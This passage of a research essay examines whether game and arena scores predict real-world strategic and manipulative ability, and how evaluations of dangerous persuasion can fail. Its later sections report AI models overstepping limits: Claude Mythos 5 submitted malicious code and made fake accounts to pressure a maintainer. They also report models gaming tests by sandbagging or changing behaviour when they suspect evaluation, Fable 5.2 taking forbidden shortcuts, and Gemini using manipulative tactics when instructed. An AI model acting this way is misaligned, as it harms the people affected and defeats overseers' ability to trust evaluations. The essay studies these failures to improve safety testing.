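Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, repeated the analysis but excluded studies that had no test before the lessons or let pupils choose whether to take part. They also compared chess with other kinds of training. The table shows effects on tasks unlike the one trained, in standard deviations, with the number of samples in brackets.

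| Training | All studies | Studies with an active control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, children | 0.13 (9) | 0.05 (3) |
| Music, children | 0.19 (36) | 0.03 (18) |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 (44) | 0.09 (27) |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 (32) | 0.10 (25) |

Small studies are more likely to be published if their results are positive. When Sala and colleagues also corrected for this, the average far-transfer effect across ten combinations of training and population was zero. Memory training still improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer), with an effect size of 0.19.

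The evidence for chess alone is thinner than that overall result suggests. It comes from three samples, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.25, so chess lessons could still have a small benefit. Sala and Gobet also ran two experiments of their own. In the larger one, 233 Italian children had 25 hours of chess, 25 hours of checkers or only their normal lessons, and then answered six mathematics questions. After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 correct answers, the checkers group 1.75 and the others 1.83. These differences could easily be due to chance.

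A much larger English trial also found no benefit. It randomly assigned school classes to learn chess (1,965 pupils) or not (1,900 pupils). But Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017) point out in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* that the pupils sat the final exams a year after the lessons ended, when a short-lived benefit could have faded. About half the pupils also scored above 75% in mathematics, which left limited room for improvement.

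All these studies measured schoolwork or general mental abilities. Chess might not improve a child's arithmetic but still teach the child to think about what an opponent will do next. Economists have tested this kind of thinking more directly in laboratory experiments with professional players.

### Professionals in laboratory games

A penalty kick in football is a simple game of strategy. In an invented example, the kicker scores 90% of the time if the goalkeeper goes the wrong way. If the goalkeeper goes the same way as the shot, the kicker scores 60% of the time on the left and 70% on the right. The kicker's equilibrium strategy is to shoot left 40% of the time and right 60%, at random. The kicker then scores 78% of the time whichever way the goalkeeper goes, so the goalkeeper can't do better by favouring one side.

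In equilibrium play of this kind, known as minimax, each option a player uses should succeed equally often, and past choices should not help predict the next one. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found both patterns in real penalty kicks.

In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional footballers and students play a laboratory game with the same mathematical structure as a penalty kick. The professionals played very close to the equilibrium, while the students were far from it. The same difference appeared in a second game that neither group had seen before. Palacios-Huerta and Volij present this as a transfer of skill from the field to the unfamiliar laboratory.

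Levitt, List and Reiley reached the opposite conclusion in 2010. They tested students, professional bridge players, world-class poker players and American professional footballers, and none of the four groups came close to equilibrium play. Poker players are a particularly good test because they have to mix bluffs and honest bets unpredictably for a living. The researchers thought the professionals most likely could not transfer their skill at mixing to an unfamiliar setting.

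A reanalysis by Wooders (2010), *Does Experience Teach?*, also makes the original footballers' play look less impressive. It found that many professionals' overall frequencies were too close to the theoretical ones. Someone who picks an option at random with a 40% probability in each of 150 rounds has more than a one-in-four chance of ending up over four percentage points away from 40%. The professionals seem instead to have balanced their choices. Unlike the students, professionals who used an option too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second, which an alert opponent could exploit.

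Professionals may not be as good at mixing as the penalty data suggest, even in their own sport. *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (Kovash and Levitt, 2009) found systematic departures from equilibrium in baseball pitching and in American football teams' choice between running and passing. Professionals' poor results in the laboratory may therefore be partly due to weak mixing skills in their own sport, as well as a failure to transfer those skills.

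Playing the equilibrium isn't always the best way to win, either. In a number-guessing contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium everybody picks 0, but people seldom do, and if the average is 33, the best choice is 22. A good player has to judge how far ahead the others are thinking. When Bühren and Frank ran such a contest with more than 6,000 chess players, grandmasters chose much as other people do, even when all their opponents were about as strong at chess as they were. Being able to look many moves ahead in chess apparently didn't change how they reasoned about the contest.

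The evidence that game experts become better strategists elsewhere is weak overall. The strongest evidence comes from the footballers' results, but they were playing a game designed to have the same structure as their job.

### Prediction without transfer

An employer may still learn something about an applicant from a chess rating. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of mental ability, according to Sala and Gobet, and stronger players tend to score higher than weaker ones. They think this is mainly because able people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it, not because chess makes people more able. If the same abilities help in negotiation, chess ratings will predict negotiating results to some extent, even though learning chess does not improve anyone's negotiating.

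Suppose general ability has a correlation of 0.5 with chess skill and 0.6 with negotiating skill, and nothing else links the two skills. Chess skill and negotiating skill would then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. But if an employer sent its weakest applicants on an intensive chess course, their chess ratings would rise and their negotiating would stay the same. The correlation would fall, and the employer would choose worse negotiators if it kept using the ratings to hire.

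An arena score could predict a model's results with people in the same indirect way, because more capable models tend to be better at many things. Dementaviciute and colleagues found a link of this kind between one persuasion test and two ordinary benchmarks. The failure of chess lessons is therefore a reason not to assume that an arena measures strategic skill in particular, but it isn't a reason to avoid using arenas to rank models. If general capability were the only link, the arena would do little to help choose between two equally capable models.

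Training a model on an arena's games is the AI equivalent of the chess course. It may raise the model's score much more than its ability to deal with people. If so, a correlation between the two measured before the training would be a poor guide to that model.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People learn chess mostly by looking at boards, separately from conversation, but a language model learns both from text in one network. Its training data include chess games, contracts, sales advice and arguments about prices. When it bargains in an arena, it uses the same language it would use with a customer. By Thorndike and Woodworth's standard, moving from price negotiation in an arena to real price negotiation is near transfer. Moving from chess to either kind of negotiation is far transfer for a person and probably for a model.

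Near transfer can also fail. The Diplomacy agent DORA played badly at the game it had trained on when the other players followed human conventions. The human studies mostly don't test this kind of change in opponent, because penalty takers and chess players have always practised against people.

Human and model training also differ in scale. A course like the Italian children's 25 hours of chess doesn't change a person's whole mind at once, but further training can adjust every part of a model's network. It could therefore improve or damage abilities with no obvious connection to the game.

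### Training a model on games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, tested far transfer in models directly. They trained small language models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game, with no mathematics or science questions. They then evaluated the models on eight reasoning benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

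| Model | Average before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A gain of ten points is far more than chess lessons have produced in children. The researchers suggest that the models picked up habits of reasoning that also work in mathematics. In Kuhn poker, a model learns to consider folding and calling as separate cases and compare the results. GPT-4.1 read samples of the models' work late in training and found this case-by-case reasoning in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It found expected-value calculations in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions. The habits appear in both places, but this doesn't show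 that they caused the higher scores.

The large gains all came from base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. Such a model may know how to solve a problem but not reliably set out the steps or give a final answer, and almost any training that rewards careful work might help. The two models that already had such training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points, differences small enough that they might not appear in a second training run. Liu and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the kind of practice mattered. Performance collapsed when models trained against an opponent that moved at random, and training against a fixed model helped less than self-play. But neither comparison shows how much of the gain was new ability.

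Later work supports the broader idea that practice in one area can help in another. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles. The share of very hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Because the puzzles had no opponent, this result doesn't replicate SPIRAL and isn't evidence about strategy. *GlyphBench* (2026) sets up a more direct comparison by training copies of one model on games, mathematics or code and testing them all on the same reasoning problems. How far such training carries over is still "actively debated", according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026).

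SPIRAL's results on other games are more relevant to arenas than its mathematics scores. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won 50% of its matches at Truth and Deception, an unfamiliar deception game. Copies that had practised only tic-tac-toe won 80%, those that had practised only poker won 82%, and those that had practised only negotiation won 83%. If practising negotiation taught a special skill at handling an opponent, it would probably have helped much more than practising tic-tac-toe. The nearly equal gains look more like a general improvement in competence.

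The copy trained only on negotiation won 63% of its negotiation matches against copies trained on the other games. Against Gemini, it won 39%, up from 16% before training. The standard instruction-trained model won 46% without this practice.

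## Can arena scores show that a dangerous capability is present or absent?

Before releasing a model, a company needs to know how much harm the model could do, wherever its skills came from. For example, somebody might use it to manipulate people on a dangerous scale. Saying that a model can or can't do this is a threshold claim, and arena scores are much better evidence that a model has the ability than that it lacks it.

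A high score shows that a model has a skill if the game can't be won without it and the counterpart reacts roughly as a person would. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, but it may also result from a refusal to play, a poor prompt, a badly designed game, or deliberate underperformance in response to signs of a test.

### How much should a score change the estimate?

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerously manipulative. Half of the dangerous models score low on a persuasion game, as do 90% of the others. The dangerous models therefore make up 100 of the 820 low scorers and 100 of the 180 high scorers. A low score lowers the estimated risk that a model is dangerous from 20% to 12%, and a high score raises it to 56%.

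Now suppose that many dangerous models refuse to play, so that they score low 80% of the time. The result depends on whether harmless models refuse too:

| How often models score low | Risk after a low score | Risk after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous 50%, harmless 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Dangerous 80%, harmless 90% | 18% | 33% |
| Dangerous 80%, harmless 96% | 17% | 56% |

When refusals can cause low scores, a low score barely changes the original 20% estimate of the risk. For a low score to reduce that estimate to 1%, dangerous models would have to score low less than 4% of the time.

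Several low scores are better evidence than one only if they have different causes. Low scores in three independent games like the one in the first row would reduce the risk to about 4%. But a model that refuses to manipulate in one game will often refuse in the next, as Claude Fable 5.1 did in MakeMeSay and MakeMePay, so the second and third low scores may add almost no evidence.

The conclusion also depends on what share of models are dangerous, which nobody knows. If it were 2%, a high score in the first game would raise the probability that a model is dangerous to only 9%, so most high-scoring models would not be dangerous.

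### What developers do with the evidence

In its original safety framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and graded each from low to critical. In its February 2025 safety report for GPT-4.5, OpenAI calls its test results a "lower bound" on what the model can do, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could reveal greater capabilities. OpenAI also warns that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a finished model. Stronger assurances might require testing during development and checking for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

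Two months later, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three other areas of capability. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to Fortune (2025), some critics singled out this removal.

There is a reasonable case for the change. An influence campaign needs accounts and an audience as well as a persuasive model, and investigators can look for the accounts and audience without knowing how persuasive the model is. But investigators can only find campaigns that have already begun, so they can't warn anyone before release that a new model is much more persuasive than the last one.

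Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework as a "critical capability level", a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts. The definition doesn't quantify "substantially", and Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the level "exploratory".

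*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in April 2026, classes manipulation as a misuse risk, along with cyberattacks and weapons. When a model refuses an instruction to manipulate someone, the refusal is a safeguard that a person trying to misuse the model may find a way around. It isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability.

xAI was still relying on MakeMeSay in 2026, when it judged Grok 4.20 a low risk, a conclusion that holds only if Grok was trying to win. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 deals with malicious influence campaigns in its section on agents, as the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, shows. The four companies therefore don't share a test or even a category for this risk, so a reader can't compare their conclusions.

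A game can also become a standard measure without much evidence to support it. The website TakeoverBench, which tracks dangerous capabilities, uses MakeMeSay to measure persuasion. Its page *Persuasion & manipulation* says that TakeoverBench chose the game mainly because OpenAI had adopted it, and acknowledges that persuading models may be qualitatively different from persuading people. The page showed a score of 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash that had not been updated in 13 months.

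### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Companies that build general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice under the Act. Akbulut and colleagues note that both the Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

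No arena can measure significant harm directly, because the people being persuaded are simulated. Experiments with real people can't either, because causing such harm on purpose would be unethical. Anyone assessing a model against the European definition therefore has to use small, harmless effects to infer whether the model could cause significant harm.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should also count manipulative attempts, even unsuccessful ones. Attempts are easier to observe before release, and the researchers consider trying to bypass someone's reasoning a harm in itself.

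### Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had people talk to one of two versions of Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. The topic was a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Both versions had a hidden goal, but one had instructions to use manipulative tactics and the other had instructions not to deceive.

Participants gave their opinion before and after, and could then back it with some of their bonus money. The table shows percentages calculated from the published counts. The first three rows cover only people who initially opposed the side that the model or the cards promoted.

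| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Changed preferred investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Invested a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Gemini clearly changed opinions about policy and investments more than the cards did. Its effect on what people did with their money was smaller, and only the difference in investing was statistically significant. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the bonuses were at most a few dollars, so the study provides little evidence about decisions involving someone's savings.

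It also can't show how much of the effect came from manipulation. People may have learned more from asking questions than from reading cards, as the researchers suggest for the investment task. The version told to manipulate changed hardly any more minds on policy and investments than the version told not to deceive. A comparison with an AI that openly argued for one side would have helped separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

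Counting manipulative tactics would have given a very different impression. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one, compared with 8.8% for the other version. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and disparaging an opposing group, but people who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to come to agree with the model.

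When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. They think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently. Some of the increase may also have come from the prompts, because the researchers could prompt Gemini more aggressively when no person would see the replies. A developer that tested only with simulated participants would have recorded more than twice as much manipulation as real people encountered.

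A language model counted the tactics. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones.

A weak effect can mislead, as the health experiment illustrates. With only a hidden goal, Gemini did no better than the cards. People may be hard to influence about supplements, but the cards were also unusually persuasive in this experiment, and the researchers suspect that Gemini's safety training on health topics made it repetitive and less engaging. If so, someone who got around that training might see much larger effects.

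Results from one country may not hold in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to spend money or take other action on policy and health, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less.

The study tested only one model, so it can't show whether an arena would rank models correctly. It also can't settle whether Gemini 3 Pro is dangerously manipulative. The model's odds of changing someone's preferred investment were 3.4 times those of the cards, but nobody has decided how high that ratio must be to count as dangerous.

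### Why use automated games at all?

Human experiments are slow and expensive. If every model needed as many participants as Gemini did, testing 13 models would take about 130,000 people. An automated game can run overnight on each new version of a model, and developers could then test on people the versions whose scores jump suddenly.

Researchers can't ethically test some harmful abilities on people, such as a model's ability to talk someone into a violent crime. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes an automated test called APE that avoids this problem by measuring only willingness. The model talks to a simulated user, and its score is how often it tries to persuade, whether or not the user would have changed their mind.

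Models differ widely in how often they try to argue for harmful positions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried 35% of the time. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time.

A high score on this test is strong evidence that a model will make harmful arguments, because the arguments are in the transcript however realistic the simulated user is. A low score is weaker evidence that it won't, because a different prompt might get it to comply. A low score also doesn't show that the model would persuade badly if it tried. Claude Opus 4.6, the next version of one of the models that mostly refused, raised more money for charity than professional canvassers in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

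Critics worry that automated games can raise false alarms as well as give false reassurance. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, hosts a version of MakeMePay for its testing software. The documentation describes the game as a test of both persuasive language and susceptibility to social engineering. A high payment rate can therefore come from a skilled con artist or a gullible victim, and researchers would have to vary the victim to tell which.

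*CogManip* (2026) shows how easily people can read more danger into a score than it measures. In this benchmark, an AI judge rated 13 models on 15 manipulative strategies across 1,000 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek v3.2 stood out. All four also score highly on a general chatbot leaderboard, and the researchers suggest that greater capability may bring a greater risk of manipulation.

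But GPT-5.4 has the second-highest general score of the models compared and wasn't in the group that manipulated most. Differences in how companies train their models could explain the pattern just as well as capability. The benchmark also measures how much manipulation the judge saw in the transcripts, which in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments poorly predicted whether people changed their minds. Zaman and colleagues found that the models that manipulate most in one setting are often not the most manipulative in another.

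### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The institute's testers find that recent models often suspect they are being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them.

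A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such changes in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers don't know how to adjust the other results.

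*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls this comparison very tentative because it used a single task and the work took a couple of days.

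A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

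This may help explain the drop in Fable 5.2's shortcuts, since the added sentence mentioned behaviour, which hinted at what the test was measuring. MakeMeSay reveals much more, because its prompt has to tell the manipulator that it is playing a game. A model might then play harder because it believes nobody will get hurt, or hold back because it guesses that a high score would count against it. No published study appears to have measured which happens in persuasion games.

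Bad behaviour in a test can matter even if the model thought nothing was real, as an incident in July 2026 shows. UK AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

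Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes it is in a simulation. The same caution applies to a model that deceives in an arena without being told to, but not to one that lies as a werewolf in Werewolf, where the rules require lying.

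Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed the test. A low score in a manipulation game could have either explanation.

### What a sound argument for absence would need

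A developer that wants to show its model is not dangerously manipulative should first define what would count as dangerous, choosing the people, the decision and the size of effect before seeing any results. A claim such as "no more than 5 extra people in 100 move their savings after a conversation" is specific enough for a study to refute, unlike "no significant risk from persuasion".

The developer also has to show that the model tried to do well. To do this, it could test a version of the model without refusal training, try many prompts and report attempts separately from successes. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect. UK AISI evaluated ten detection methods in December 2025, and OpenAI made sandbagging a research category when it removed persuasion from its list of tracked categories.

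Next, the test needs checking against models known to be persuasive. Human experiments have identified some, including Claude Opus 4.6. If one of them scores low on a game, a low score for a new model is very weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Passing this check isn't enough, though. To show with 95% confidence that a game catches more than 96% of dangerous models, roughly the rate that a 1% risk required in the earlier example, it would have to catch all of about 80 dangerous models tested. Nobody has 80 models known to be dangerous, so a game's record alone can't justify that much confidence.

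Results from human participants should include an upper limit on the effect as well as an average. In Akbulut and colleagues' health experiment, the version of Gemini told to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences about as often as the cards did, with an odds ratio of 1.04. But the 95% interval reached 1.32, so the data are also compatible with a moderate effect. The developer should compare that upper limit with the danger threshold it chose in advance.

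To check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, testers can run the same scenario with and without signs that it is a test, and with different hints about its purpose. They can also compare the results with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun tracking the difference between the two. If the model behaves consistently, a low score is more believable, although a model that detects the test in every version could also behave consistently.

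An experiment can miss a persuasive effect that is small per person but affects many people at scale. If a model changed the mind of one extra person in 200, that would be 50,000 people across 10 million conversations. An experiment would need roughly 160,000 people in each group to detect this effect with 80% power, assuming about half of people would otherwise hold the view. A developer worried about mass influence would therefore have to keep looking for it in how people use the model after release.
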